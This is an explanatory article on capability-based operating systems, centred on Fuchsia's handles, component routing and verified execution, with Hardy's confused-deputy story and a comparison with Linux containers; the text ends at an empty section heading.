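# Capability-based operating systems such as Fuchsia, and how well they confine untrusted software

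## What is a capability, and how does it differ from ordinary permissions?

A capability-based operating system lets a program act on a file, a device or another program only if it holds a capability, which is an unforgeable reference to that object together with the rights to use it. Google's Fuchsia works this way, as do the earlier systems KeyKOS and EROS and seL4, a very small kernel whose developers proved its code correct. Windows, macOS and Linux mostly check which account a program runs under and let the program do whatever that account's owner may do. Software that the user has no particular reason to trust, such as a free game or a library bundled with another program, therefore starts with all of the user's access.

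A process is a running program with its own memory, which other processes cannot access. The kernel is the part of the operating system that runs with full control of the machine and keeps processes apart. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes how hardware supports this separation. One bit in the processor is on when the kernel is running and off when an ordinary program is running. While the bit is off, the processor will not execute any instruction that would change which memory the program can reach. An ordinary program can switch the bit on only through an instruction that, in the same step, jumps to a planned entry point in the kernel. This jump is called a system call. A process must make a system call to open a file or send a network packet, and the kernel either does the work or returns an error.

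Security therefore depends heavily on the kernel being correct. A system's trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim about the system to hold, and on an ordinary machine it includes the whole kernel. In an early revision of the *seL4 whitepaper*, Gernot Heiser, an operating-systems researcher at UNSW Sydney, estimated that the Linux kernel has roughly 20 million lines of source code and tens of thousands of bugs. A bug that lets an attacker run code with the privileged bit on gives the attacker control of the machine. A microkernel reduces the amount of privileged code by leaving drivers, file systems and networking to ordinary processes. *The seL4 microkernel*, from the research group Trustworthy Systems, puts the group's seL4 kernel at about 12,000 lines of C. Small kernels and capabilities are separate ideas, though they have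 often been used together.

### Two ways to give a program a file

Suppose Ana picks a letter in a word processor's file dialog. Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017), a blogger's introduction to the subject, traces what happens next on a conventional system. The operating system turns her choice into a path, a string of characters such as `/home/ana/letter.doc`, and passes it to the word processor. The word processor sends the path back in a system call to open the file. The kernel then checks the file's access control list, a list kept with a resource that specifies which users or groups may do what to it. Ana may write to the letter, so the kernel opens it.

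Nothing in this exchange ties the path the word processor sends to the letter Ana picked. The word processor could send any other path, and the kernel would still check whether Ana is allowed to do this. It could encrypt her photographs or send her tax return to a stranger, because Ana is allowed to do those things herself.

On Unix systems the list is usually very short. Each file stores an owner number, a group number and nine bits that record whether the owner, the group and everybody else may read, write or execute it. In the university lecture *Object Capabilities*, Heiser (2025) calls this a compressed access control list and notes that user number 0, the superuser, passes every check. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) call this kind of power ambient authority, which a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to doors that have no keys and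 open when the right person walks up.

In the other arrangement, the word processor starts with access to nothing. Ana picks her letter in the same dialog, which belongs to the operating system. The system opens the letter and passes the opened file to the word processor. Ana notices no difference and answers no security questions. The program can still ruin the letter, but it cannot access her other files or send the letter anywhere, because it has no network connection. The opened file that the word processor receives is a capability.

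A program can make up a path, but it cannot make up a capability. In most designs, the kernel keeps each process's capabilities in a table outside the program's own memory, and the process refers to the entries by number. A program that holds entry 7 can guess 8, but that number refers only to the program's own table, and the call fails if the entry is empty. Fuchsia's kernel looks up numbers it calls handles in a similar way. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a hardware version, in which every word of memory has an extra bit that is on when the word holds a capability. Ordinary store instructions turn the bit off, so a program that tampers with a capability ends up with plain data.

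A capability combines a reference with rights, so a capability to read a file is different from a capability to write it. A holder can derive a weaker capability from a stronger one, which the literature calls attenuation. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) holds that passing a capability is easy but attenuating one is not. That seems too strong for plain rights, because the first capability design, from 1966, already had an instruction that copied a capability to another process with whatever rights the giver specified. The claim is reasonable for finer limits. If Ana wants to share only her letters from March, somebody has to write a small program that filters access to the folder.

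Capabilities are meant to support least privilege, one of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles for designing protection, which says that every program should run with only the privileges its job needs. A word processor that holds a capability for just one letter comes close to meeting it. Under least privilege, an accident does less damage, and if someone misuses a privilege, fewer programs need an audit.

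Unix already has something close to capabilities. When a Unix program opens a file, the kernel returns a small number called a file descriptor, which the program can pass to another process. Miller and colleagues consider descriptors nearly but not quite capabilities, because an access control list governs the sockets over which processes pass them. Saltzer and Schroeder had observed in 1975 that most real systems mix the two forms, using lists for people and capabilities for speed. Fuchsia and seL4 differ from these mixed systems mainly in that a program cannot gain access to a resource by naming it and relying on its user's account.

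### Hardy's compiler

The best-known argument for capabilities comes from an accident with a billing file. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a story he describes as nearly true, from about eleven years earlier, when he worked at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The staff later added code that collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to (SYSX)STAT, a name fixed inside the compiler. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory. That directory also held the company's billing records, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. One day a user who had learned that name gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open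 the file for writing, the operating system allowed it because of the license, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Every check worked as designed. The user had no right to write to BILL, but the compiler made the request, and it ran with both the user's rights and those granted by its licence. The operating system checked whether either set of rights allowed the write, and the licence's did. Nothing in the request showed on whose behalf the compiler was acting. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy, meaning one that is tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it.

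Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds a problem with each. The compiler could reject output files in other people's directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could reject anything in SYSX, but someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there too. It could reject BILL by name, but then someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Limiting the licence to the statistics file would protect BILL, but a user could then name STAT as the output file. Hardy concludes that the code for writing debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong when somebody else granted the licence. The rules for when a program could open a file also kept growing, and the last time he wrote them down they needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

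Tymshare tried to fix this with a new system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. The call worked for the billing file, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and others needed to choose among rights to things other than files.

With capabilities, the staff give the compiler a write capability for the statistics file, and the user gives it a second capability for wherever the debugging output should go. The compiler uses the first to write statistics and the second to write debugging output. To repeat the attack, the user would have to supply a write capability for BILL, which the user does not have. The user cannot direct the output to STAT either. Because the compiler does not pass along a file name, the operating system never combines the user's choice of file with the compiler's right to write.

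The problem outlasted 1970s timesharing. Heiser gives an example with gcc, a standard Unix compiler, set up to run with the rights of an administrators' group so that it can append to a log. Alice, who is not in the group, destroys the log by naming it as her output file. Heiser also uses the example to distinguish capabilities from the Linux feature of the same name, which is a set of flags that divide up the superuser's powers. Miller and colleagues point out that one of these is the power to change the owner of any file on the system. The flags limit which system calls a process can make, not which objects it can reach, so they do not help in the gcc case.

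In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) give what they believe is the first formal definition of freedom from confused-deputy attacks. A program is free of these attacks if, for every location an attacker would like to change, either the attacker cannot affect the value that ends up there or the attacker could have written that value without help. The compiler fails this test when it uses access lists and passes when it uses capabilities.

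Other programs remain vulnerable even with capabilities. In one example from Rajani and colleagues, a privileged program copies a value from a place the attacker can write to a place the attacker cannot. The attacker chooses the value but never names the destination. Attacks that pass database commands through a web server work this way. In another example, the privileged program writes either 41 or 42, depending on a yes-or-no value that the attacker controls. Capabilities are guaranteed to prevent such attacks only if the privileged code never holds a write capability for anything the attacker cares about, a restriction that Rajani and colleagues concede is extremely strong. Banning all influence would be absurd, because it would also rule out legitimate effects, such as a customer changing the billing file by submitting a longer program to the compiler and getting a bigger bill.

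So capabilities stop an attacker from choosing which object a deputy acts on, provided the deputy doesn't mix up its capabilities. Miller and colleagues note that a program can still go wrong if it tries each of its capabilities until one works. Long chains of requests are harder to protect. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) says that capabilities solve the problem for a single call, but that it remains for programs in the middle of a chain that hold several unrelated authorities at once. For the same reason, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) treats any AI agent acting for a chain of people as a potential confused deputy.

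### The same table, read two ways

A sceptic can accept all of this and still suspect that the difference is one of bookkeeping. The suspicion goes back to a picture from Lampson (1971), in *Protection*. Lampson described the state of any protection system as a matrix, with a row for each domain (for present purposes, each program), a column for each object, and the permitted kinds of access in the cells. For three programs and three files in a shop like Tymshare's it might look like this:

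| | Statistics file | Billing file | Ana's source file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | write | write | read |
| Accounting program | – | read, write | – |
| Ana's editor | – | – | read, write |

A real matrix would be enormous and nearly empty, so nobody stores it whole. A system can store it by columns, attaching the note "compiler: write; accounting program: read, write" to the billing file, which gives an access control list. Or it can store it by rows, attaching the note "statistics file: write; billing file: write; Ana's source file: read" to the compiler, which gives a list of capabilities. Miller and colleagues use the name "Equivalence Myth" for the belief that the two systems must be equivalent because the cells are the same. As evidence that people held this belief, they include a footnote in which the security researcher David Wagner agrees to be named as someone who did.

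At any given moment, an administrator can learn the same things from access lists as from capabilities, and only the effort differs. To find out who can reach the billing file, an administrator with access lists reads one list. With capabilities, the administrator has to search every program's holdings, which Saltzer and Schroeder count as a drawback. Capabilities make it easier to find out everything the compiler can reach, and that information is more useful for confining untrusted software.

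Miller and colleagues reply that the matrix is a snapshot, and that comparing two systems requires saying how each gets from one snapshot to the next. Their most important point is that references run in opposite directions in the two systems. An entry in the billing file's access list refers to the compiler and gives the compiler no way to refer to the file, so the system needs a separate set of file names, which anyone can use. An entry in the compiler's capability list refers to the file, so it can both identify the file and prove the right to use it. In Hardy's accident, the user supplied the name, the staff supplied the right, and the operating system put them together. Miller and colleagues argue that a system of access lists cannot, even in principle, make a single reference carry both.

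Miller and colleagues also argue that access lists force a coarse view of who is acting. Each list has to name its subjects, which is practical only if they are few and long-lived, so in practice they are user accounts. It would be impractical to add a process that runs for two seconds to the list of every file it might need. A capability system gives each new process its own table, initially empty, so each process can have a different set of rights. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that this argument applies to the systems people have built, not to what is possible. Lampson's own proposal would have allowed individual processes as subjects. Phones have since moved some way in that direction by giving each app its own identity, although two running copies of one program would still share that identity's rights.

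The last difference is who may change the matrix. With access lists, whoever owns a file can edit the file's whole list. With capabilities, a program manages the capabilities it holds and can pass them on. Lampson did supply rules for changing the cells. A program with "owner" access to an object can add any right to that object for anyone. A program can copy a right it holds if the right carries a copy flag, which he introduced so that a half-tested subprogram could not give access away at will. A program with "control" over another can remove rights from the other's row. Most people who remembered the matrix forgot these rules. Miller and colleagues observe that anyone who includes them is comparing two systems with different rules and can no longer call them equivalent.

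Rajani and colleagues later proved a version of this difference using a small programming language with two sets of rules. Under the access-control rules, the system checks a program's rights when it writes to a location. Under the capability rules, the system checks when the program first gets a reference that would let it write there. The access-control rules allow every step that the capability rules allow, but they also let a program run to the end if it stores a reference to a forbidden location and never uses it. The capability rules stop that program. Both sets of rules protect the same locations from unauthorised writing.

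That result supports only the point that references and rights go together, and does not affect the other two arguments. Their capability rules also compare every value a program computes against an explicit policy, which takes a lot of computation, whereas practical systems rely on references that programs cannot forge. Hardy's billing file is still the stronger case against equivalence.

### How capabilities spread

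If a program can use an object only by holding a reference to it, the program's access depends on how it can get references. The object-capability model, the strict form of the capability model that Miller and colleagues defend, allows four ways to get one.

When a machine starts, some program must already hold the capabilities for hardware such as the disk and the network card. On seL4, an initial program called the root task sets up the other programs and grants them their rights, as the seL4 Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions on seL4* explains. After that, a program that creates a new object receives the first capability for it, which no other program has at that moment. A program that creates another program can give it any of the capabilities it holds itself. A program can also introduce two others. For example, if the command shell in which Ana types holds a capability for the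 compiler and a capability for her output file, it can send the compiler a message containing the capability for the file. The shell needs the first capability to reach the compiler and the second to have something to send. The compiler cannot take the file's capability from the shell.

These rules exclude much that programmers are used to. A program cannot look up an object in a global directory unless someone gave it the directory, and running under a user's account does not give it that user's rights. If programs and objects are drawn as dots and capabilities as arrows, two clusters with no arrows between them will stay unconnected whatever code runs inside them, as long as nothing outside has arrows into both. People disagreed for decades about whether this is enough to stop a program from passing on the capabilities it holds, and whether an owner can take access back.

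The arrows still do not show everything a program can do. Habitat Chronicles distinguishes permission, meaning the access settings, from authority, meaning what someone can actually do. On a Unix system, an ordinary user has no permission to edit the password file, but has the authority to change their own password by running a command that does have that permission. Likewise, in a capability system, a program with a single capability may be able to do a great deal if that capability is for a service that will do many things on its behalf.

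### From 1966 to Fuchsia

The word "capability" dates from 1966, when Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT used it in the design of a hypothetical operating system. Levy's *Early Capability Architectures* describes processes that each had a list of capabilities and referred to them by position. A child process began with an empty list and could receive only what its parent held. MIT built a first version on a PDP-1 minicomputer, which students used until the mid-1970s, and a Chicago group tried to put the scheme into hardware but never finished the machine. Tymshare's spinoff Key Logic, where Hardy became senior architect, sold KeyKOS for IBM mainframes in the 1980s. According to Habitat Chronicles, some customers' KeyKOS processes ran for years, and a few continued even when the computer was replaced. Hardy and his colleagues had feared that capabilities would take up most of the storage,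 but their systems were usually smaller than comparable ones with access lists, because one mechanism replaced many. EROS succeeded KeyKOS in the 1990s. The Australian laboratory NICTA then designed seL4 from scratch, heavily influenced by KeyKOS. The team completed the kernel's proof in 2009, according to a lecture by Reusch, Hille and colleagues (2026). Google brought the idea to consumer devices with Fuchsia. *Secure*, a page of Fuchsia's documentation, states that applications have "no ambient authority" and can interact only with objects to which they have been explicitly granted access.

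## How does Fuchsia limit what a program can reach?

Fuchsia limits what a program can reach mainly through its kernel, Zircon, and a program called component manager. Zircon checks each attempt to use an object against a table of the capabilities that the process holds. Component manager runs outside the kernel and supplies those capabilities when a piece of software starts. Zircon contains no code for files, folders, networks or user accounts, so a rule such as "this program may read my pictures" has to come from component manager and the ordinary processes that store files.

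### Objects, handles and rights

Zircon treats everything it manages as an object, including processes, threads, blocks of memory and the two-ended message pipes called channels. Fuchsia's *Zircon fundamentals* lists memory management, scheduling and communication between processes as the kernel's core jobs, but says that minimality is not a goal. Gonyeo, the technical lead of the Google team that builds Fuchsia's component framework, gave a talk at the open-source conference FOSDEM in 2025. The slides, *Fuchsia Components and Linux Containers*, list file systems, drivers, networking, users and groups among the things that Linux keeps in its kernel and Fuchsia does not. Because Zircon has no users, it has no superuser, and an access control list in the kernel would have no users to list.

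A process refers to its capabilities by 32-bit numbers called handles. For each handle, the kernel stores a reference to the object, a set of rights, and the process that owns the handle, according to Fuchsia's *Zircon Handles*.

According to Fuchsia's *Zircon Kernel Concepts*, the kernel makes three checks when a process makes a system call on a handle. The handle's number must appear in the process's own handle table. The object must be of the right type, so a handle to a thread will not work where the call needs an event. The handle must also carry the right that the operation requires. Fuchsia's reference on kernel objects says that the objects themselves do no authorisation checks, and that one process can hold two handles to the same object with different rights.

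Fuchsia's table of rights has 25 entries. Most cover operations on the object a handle refers to, such as reading it, writing it, mapping it into memory or, if it is a process, killing it. Two cover the handle itself. A process cannot copy a handle without the "duplicate" right or send it to another process without the "transfer" right.

Attenuation takes a single system call. For example, a program that has decoded a photograph into a block of memory, and holds every right to that block, can request a second handle with only the rights to read and map it. Fuchsia's *zx_handle_duplicate* specifies that the copy's rights must be the same as the original's or a subset of them. Another call replaces a handle with one that has fewer rights and invalidates the original, so a program can give up rights before it processes risky input. As an exception, a program can add the right to execute a block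 of memory as code, but only with a special permission that Fuchsia grants sparingly.

To share the photograph, the first program writes the weaker handle into a channel. The kernel removes the handle from the sender's table, keeps it until the receiver reads the message, and then adds it to the receiver's table. To keep its own access, a sender must copy the handle first. If the receiver closes its end without reading the message, the kernel closes the handle. The sender can also trim rights as it sends. In an example from Fuchsia's *Life of a handle in FIDL* (FIDL is the language Fuchsia's developers use to define messages between programs), the sender specifies that the receiver should be able to map, read and write a block of memory. The kernel confirms that the sender's handle has at least those rights and strips all the others, including "duplicate" and "transfer", so the receiver can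 use the memory but cannot pass the handle on.

### A process that starts with nothing

A new Fuchsia process cannot execute code, allocate memory or use any kernel object, according to Fuchsia's *Sandboxing*, so its creator has to supply everything. The creator receives a handle to the new process's address space, maps the program's code and a stack into it, and starts the first thread. That thread receives one handle from the creator, normally one end of a channel through which the creator can send more handles.

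*Zircon Kernel Concepts* sorts system calls into groups, which show what the code could still do if the creator loaded it but passed no handles. It could make the very few calls that have no restrictions, such as reading the clock or sleeping. It could not make most calls, because they take a handle as their first argument. Calls in a third group create new objects without needing a handle. The process could create a channel, for instance, but it would own both ends and could only send messages to itself. It could also create memory objects and fill them, which would reveal nothing to it but would use up the machine's memory.

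Jobs deal with that third group. A job is a container for processes and other jobs, and all jobs form a single tree under a root job that the kernel creates at boot. Someone with the right to set a job's policy can forbid the processes in it to create channels, memory objects, sockets or further processes. If a process breaks the policy, the kernel can refuse the call, pause the thread for a debugger or kill the process, according to Fuchsia's *zx_job_set_policy*. It can respond the same way when a process uses an invalid handle number, so a program that guesses at handle numbers may be killed on its first wrong guess. The policy must be set while the job is empty, and jobs further down the tree inherit it.

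Job policies restrict a process based on the group it belongs to, regardless of which handles it holds, so they are not capabilities. Fuchsia needs them because some system calls require no handle. Creating a process does require a handle to a job, and according to Gonyeo's slides, an ordinary piece of Fuchsia software starts with a handle to its own job but cannot launch other processes because the job's policy forbids it. Software that needs to start processes must either get access to a service that does so on its behalf or be on a short list of exceptions.

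The rights table still marks the right to create processes and jobs inside a job as not yet implemented. This seems out of date, at least for jobs, because a kernel source file from Fuchsia (2026) checks for that right whenever a program creates a new job.

### From handles to paths

Most programs are written to open files by path. Fuchsia supports this, but gives each program its own namespace instead of a shared file system root. When a program starts, it receives a table that maps path prefixes to handles. One program's table might map `/pictures` to a folder of holiday photographs, while another's maps it to a folder of scanned receipts or has no entry for it.

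If the program opens `/pictures/cat.jpg`, a library inside its own process finds the handle for `/pictures` and sends a message over it requesting `cat.jpg`. A file system, which is another ordinary process, answers the request. The kernel only carries the message. The word processor in the first section could name any file on Ana's computer, and the kernel would check it against her account. On Fuchsia, the program can't open a path that starts outside the table, because the library has no handle to send the request over.

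Unix programs often use `..` to move up a folder tree, and attackers use it to escape from folders. According to its namespace documentation, Fuchsia doesn't allow this in requests to a directory, which can only go deeper. The library can still accept a path such as `/pictures/../secrets`, but it shortens the path to `/secrets` before it sends anything, then looks that up in the program's own table.

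The kernel cannot enforce a read-only folder, because a program accesses a folder through a handle to a channel and needs the kernel's "write" right on that channel even to send a request to read a file. Instead, the process that serves the folder must record that the connection is read-only and refuse requests to change anything. The trusted computing base for Ana's pictures therefore includes the file server as well as the kernel.

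Component manager builds the namespaces. Nearly all Fuchsia software outside the kernel, from file systems to applications, runs as components, each in its own sandbox. Components form a tree in which each one except the root has a parent. Every component has a manifest, a text file in which its developer states how to run it, what it needs and what it provides.

Fuchsia's *Capabilities* defines the small vocabulary that manifests use. A component lists what it provides under `capabilities` and what it needs under `use`. It uses `expose` to make a capability available to its parent and `offer` to make one available to a child. A capability reaches its user only if every component along the way from the provider passes it on, a process Fuchsia calls capability routing. Because most capabilities reach a component through its parent, the parent largely determines the child's sandbox.

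Components can route more than files. A protocol capability opens a channel to a program that handles a particular set of messages, and a directory capability gives access to a folder. A storage capability gives a component a private writable folder, so a program can save its settings without needing access to the user's documents.

### An untrusted image viewer

Suppose Ana has an image viewer from a developer she knows nothing about. It should read one folder of pictures and write error messages to the system log. A suitable manifest would look like this, leaving out the display service that a real viewer would also need:

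```
{
    program: {
        runner: "elf",
        binary: "bin/viewer",
    },
    use: [
        {
            directory: "pictures",
            rights: [ "r*" ],
            path: "/pictures",
        },
        {
            protocol: "fuchsia.logger.LogSink",
        },
    ],
}
```

The `program` block gives the file to run and the runner that starts it, in this case the runner for ordinary compiled programs. The first entry under `use` is a request for a folder with read access (`r*`), to appear at `/pictures`. The second is a request for the log service. The manifest has no entries for the network, Ana's documents or other programs.

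The viewer's developer wrote this file, so it can only be a request. The permission comes from components above the viewer in the tree, which on a simplified system might look like this:

```
root
├── archivist     (collects log messages)
├── photo-store   (serves the pictures folder)
└── apps
    └── viewer
```

`archivist` exposes the log service to `root`, and `photo-store` exposes the pictures folder to it. The manifest for `root` offers `apps` the log service and a read-only version of the folder, and the manifest for `apps` offers both to `viewer`. If the viewer's developer had asked for write access to the pictures, the request would have had no valid route, because no component above the viewer offers that access.

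When the viewer starts, its namespace has an entry for `/pictures` and another for `/svc`, the folder where Fuchsia components conventionally find services. Fuchsia's *Life of a protocol open* explains that a directory capability puts a handle to the folder itself into the namespace, while a protocol capability puts in a handle to the folder that contains the protocol. Component manager serves `/svc` for as long as the viewer runs, and the `/pictures` entry leads to a different process.

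When the viewer needs to log an error about a damaged file, the library in its process creates a new channel and gets a handle for each end. The library then finds the handle listed for `/svc` and uses it to send a request to open `fuchsia.logger.LogSink`, with one of the new channel's handles attached. So far, the kernel has created the channel and moved one handle from the viewer to component manager.

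Component manager then finds which component should receive that end. It starts with the viewer's parent, `apps`, and looks for an offer of the log service to `viewer`. The offer gives `apps`' own parent as its source, so component manager moves up to `root`, where the matching offer gives `archivist` as the source. It moves down to `archivist` and stops there, because `archivist` exposes the service from itself. Component manager starts `archivist` if it is not running, then forwards the end of the channel to `archivist`'s outgoing directory, the folder in which a component publishes what it provides.

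From then on, the viewer and `archivist` hold opposite ends of one channel and exchange messages directly. This saves time, but it also means that component manager cannot inspect or filter what the viewer sends. Only `archivist` can limit the messages. The route therefore allows the viewer to write a description of Ana's photographs into the log.

Suppose next that the viewer tries to reach the network, either because its developer planned it or because an attacker took over the viewer with a malformed picture. Zircon's socket objects only connect processes on the same machine, so programs reach the internet through a protocol called `fuchsia.posix.socket.Provider`. Fuchsia's *Software isolation model* shows that `/svc` for the system's own HTTP client contains the socket provider, a protocol for looking up host names, and the log service. The viewer's `/svc` contains only the log service,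 so its request to open the socket provider fails.

The developer could release an update that lists the socket provider under `use`. The name would then appear in the viewer's `/svc`, but the viewer still could not connect. When it first tried, component manager would check `apps`, find no offer of the socket provider to `viewer`, log an error and close the channel. Ana would not see a permission dialog, because the connection does not depend on her approval. Somebody would have to change the manifest of `apps`, and perhaps of `root`, before the viewer could connect.

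Every component gets a few capabilities without an offer. It can read its own package at `/pkg` and use a protocol for managing its own children. Neither gives it access to the network or to Ana's other files.

An attacker who controls the viewer gets only the viewer's handles, but a bug in component manager or in the kernel could still give that attacker much more. *Understanding Fuchsia Security* (Pagano, Verderame and Merlo, 2021), an outside description based on the source code of August 2021, therefore goes too far in arguing that privilege escalation attacks are impossible because Fuchsia has no users and no global root. The paper also identifies component manager as a critical point whose compromise could severely affect the whole system.

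### Checks before the system runs

Component manager looks for a route only when a component opens the path, so a developer who forgets an offer may not find out until the program fails on somebody's device. Even a complete chain of offers does not guarantee that the capability will be available, since an update to one package can break the chain, and a component may fail to provide what its manifest declares.

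Fuchsia's developers analyse the manifests when they build the system, to catch such mistakes earlier. Their tool, Scrutiny, traces capabilities through the component tree without running anything, using the command `ffx scrutiny verify routes`. Fuchsia's *Scrutiny* describes the tool's purpose as finding components that request capabilities they aren't offered. A build rule from Fuchsia (2021) applies the check to every protocol and directory listed under `use`, and also compares the rights for directories. The check would report an error if the viewer's manifest requested write access or the socket provider.

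The check accepts a list of exceptions. One entry in Fuchsia's *verify routes exceptions allowlist.json5* concerns `fshost`, a system component that manages file systems. The manifest for `fshost` requests a capability called `build-info`, which the system's security policy does not allow it to use. The entry lets the build succeed even though this route would fail.

In addition to the manifests, Fuchsia has a security policy that lists which components, identified by their position in the tree, may do certain sensitive things. Its *JobPolicyAllowlists* covers components that may create processes directly and components that may turn memory into executable code. A component must request either power in its own manifest and also appear on the list, so a developer cannot gain the power by editing the manifest alone. Fuchsia's developers test the code that checks capability policy both on a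 Fuchsia system and on the computer that builds it, so that it gives the same results on both.

Other checks cover the product as a whole. Fuchsia's *Build-Integrated Verification Procedures* describes how the build compares the pre-installed packages with a manually vetted list. For Google's own products, the build also compares component settings with values that developers have recorded as safe. A build will fail if it leaves on a component's debugging switch that should be off on customers' devices.

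These tools can check that every route is complete and that nothing outside the lists holds the listed powers, but not whether a route should exist. If the manifest of `apps` offered the socket provider to the viewer, the route check would succeed, and the viewer could send Ana's pictures anywhere. The check still makes such a grant easier to find, because a reviewer can read it in the manifests instead of searching the program's code.

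Software added after the system is built is harder to check in advance. A component can add children while the system is running, in a group called a collection, and an image viewer that Ana downloads would probably go in one. The build tools cannot examine the manifest of a program that has not been written yet, but they can examine what the parent offers to the collection, and the viewer can receive nothing beyond that from its parent.

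### Which code may run at all

Besides routing, which controls what a program can reach, Fuchsia uses verified execution to control where machine code may come from. According to Fuchsia's *Verified Execution*, the goal is to ensure that all executable code is trustworthy. It is meant to counter two kinds of attack. In one, an attacker feeds malicious input to a running program to make it execute the attacker's code. In the other, an attacker who already controls the kernel alters the device's storage to keep that control after a restart.

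To counter the second attack, each stage of the boot process checks the next one before running it. The process begins with code and a public key that nobody can change, for example because the manufacturer has burned them into the chip. That code checks the first bootloader, and the last bootloader checks an image that contains Zircon and an exact description of the package management system. The package management system then checks all remaining software. If an attacker has altered the system, restarting it should remove the changes. Hardware rollback protection prevents the attacker from installing an old but genuine version that still has a known vulnerability.

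The package system relies on BlobFS, a file system that names each file by a hash of its contents. A hash is a short number computed from data so that finding other data with the same number is infeasible. To compute a file's name, BlobFS uses a Merkle tree. It hashes each block of the file, then hashes groups of those hashes, and continues until one hash remains. The system can check each block as it loads it, without reading the rest of the file, and any change to the contents would change the file's name. For core system packages, a list of approved hashes comes with the verified boot image. For packages downloaded later, the system checks a signature and the hashes every time it loads the package, not just when it installs it.

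Fuchsia defends against malicious input by restricting which memory a program can execute. On many systems a program can write data into memory and then mark that memory as executable, so an attacker who finds a bug in the image viewer's decoder can hide machine code in a picture and run it. On Fuchsia, a handle to a block of memory normally lacks the "execute" right. Fuchsia's *zx_vmo_replace_as_executable* describes the call that adds this right, which requires a second handle to a special system resource called VMEX. A job's policy can exempt a process from needing the second handle, but the allowlist for executable memory determines whether a component gets this exemption. The viewer has neither the handle nor the exemption, so it cannot make memory executable. It receives its own code in memory that is already executable and that the package system has checked.

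Verified execution therefore limits an attacker who takes over the viewer to the code already there. The attacker may still be able to run fragments of that code in an unintended order, which takes more work but can be enough to misuse the viewer's capabilities. Verified execution also restricts useful software such as web browsers, which speed up JavaScript by compiling it to machine code as they run. Fuchsia's policies rarely allow this.

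The project has been reducing the amount of storage code that holds this power. Fuchsia's *RFC-0225* proposes storing the same hash-named files in a newer file system called Fxfs, and one of its aims is that verified execution should not depend on trusting Fxfs. A later change took the VMEX resource away from BlobFS. A separate program, pkg-cache, now creates the executable memory for files from one of the storage interfaces.

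Ana's viewer is a difficult case for these rules because the maker of her device never approved it. Some special-purpose devices will not run such code. For devices that allow it, *Verified Execution* distinguishes between code that someone acting as the device's administrator has explicitly authorised and code that arrives incidentally, such as a script on a web page. Authorised code can run directly on the processor, isolated from the core system, while incidental code must run in an interpreter or under some other strict confinement. A signature or hash establishes which code is running, not whether it is safe, so a correctly signed viewer can still do anything its capabilities permit.

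### Components and Linux containers

On Linux, people often isolate software in containers, which are groups of ordinary processes that share the machine's kernel but get their own view of files, networks and other processes. Docker is the best-known tool for making them. In the 2025 FOSDEM talk *comparing fuchsia components and linux containers*, Gonyeo describes joining Google in 2018 after working on rkt, a competitor to Docker, and finding that Fuchsia's team was building something very similar. Most of the team had come from Android and Chrome and were not experts on Docker. Both systems put a program and the libraries it needs into a package, store the package in pieces named by their hashes, reassemble the pieces into a folder on the target machine, and start a process with that folder as part of its private view.

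Fuchsia components and containers differ in what they can access before anyone configures them. A default component has handles to its own process, its own job and its package folder. It has no writable storage and cannot use the network, start other processes or write to the log. A container can make any outbound network connection unless someone restricts it. A reviewer can also learn more about a program's connections from a component's manifest than from a Dockerfile, the file that describes a Docker container. In Gonyeo's comparison of the two files, the manifest has to request the log service, while the Dockerfile need not list any service that the program connects to. For incoming connections, the Dockerfile gives the port number 3000, and the manifest names the exact protocol that the component uses.

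Gonyeo explains Fuchsia's model to Linux programmers by asking them to imagine a process that could use only file descriptors, the numbers that stand for open files. The process would start in an empty folder with a few descriptors already open. It could not open `hello.txt` by name alone, only relative to a folder whose descriptor it already held. Linux has a call that opens files this way, but it also has one that needs only a name, and many others that take no descriptor. Containers restrict what those calls can find. Fuchsia's kernel, Zircon, has no call that opens a file by name.

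Some of the differences come from what people use the two systems for. Components on a Fuchsia device run on one machine and can share memory by sending each other handles. For example, a new process that needs a library sends the library's name to the process that started it and gets back a handle to a block of memory containing the library. Containers that work together may be on different continents, so they usually communicate over a network. They also tend to cope better when one crashes, because their operators expect machines to fail and can start a replacement elsewhere. Gonyeo's slides list weaker tolerance of failures between sandboxes as a characteristic of Fuchsia's design.

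A Fuchsia package typically has a manifest, an executable and the libraries it requires, whereas container images often include a shell, a package manager and other tools for convenience. An attacker who takes over a program in such a container can use those tools. Fuchsia components can also contain other components. For example, the `network` component has no program of its own and wraps several others, including the network stack, the HTTP client and the program that looks up host names. The network team maintains the wrapper and decides which of the internal connections the rest of the system can see. Containers usually rely on separate software, such as Kubernetes or Docker Compose, for this kind of arrangement.

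Gonyeo cautions that this picture of containers dates largely from 2018. Many of the contrasts also depend on configuration, since an administrator can start a container with no network, a read-only file system and a minimal image. A careful administrator could give the image viewer access to much the same things in a container as on Fuchsia. But the viewer would still make system calls to a kernel that contains the file systems, drivers and network code, and a bug in any part it can reach could let it escape the container.

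## Where does Fuchsia fall short of its own design?

Fuchsia isolates most programs from each other as its designers intended, but it falls short in several ways. Its limits on memory and processor time are weak, some components share a process, and components can grant some capabilities at run time, which the build-time checks cannot detect. The developers listed most of these gaps in Fuchsia's *Original Principles*, which records how much of each idea behind the component framework they had built by about April 2022. They have since closed some of the gaps. For example, drivers and file systems were plain processes in 2022, but Fuchsia's *Component-based software* now counts both as components and names only a few low-level exceptions, such as bootloaders.

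### Capabilities that arrive without an offer

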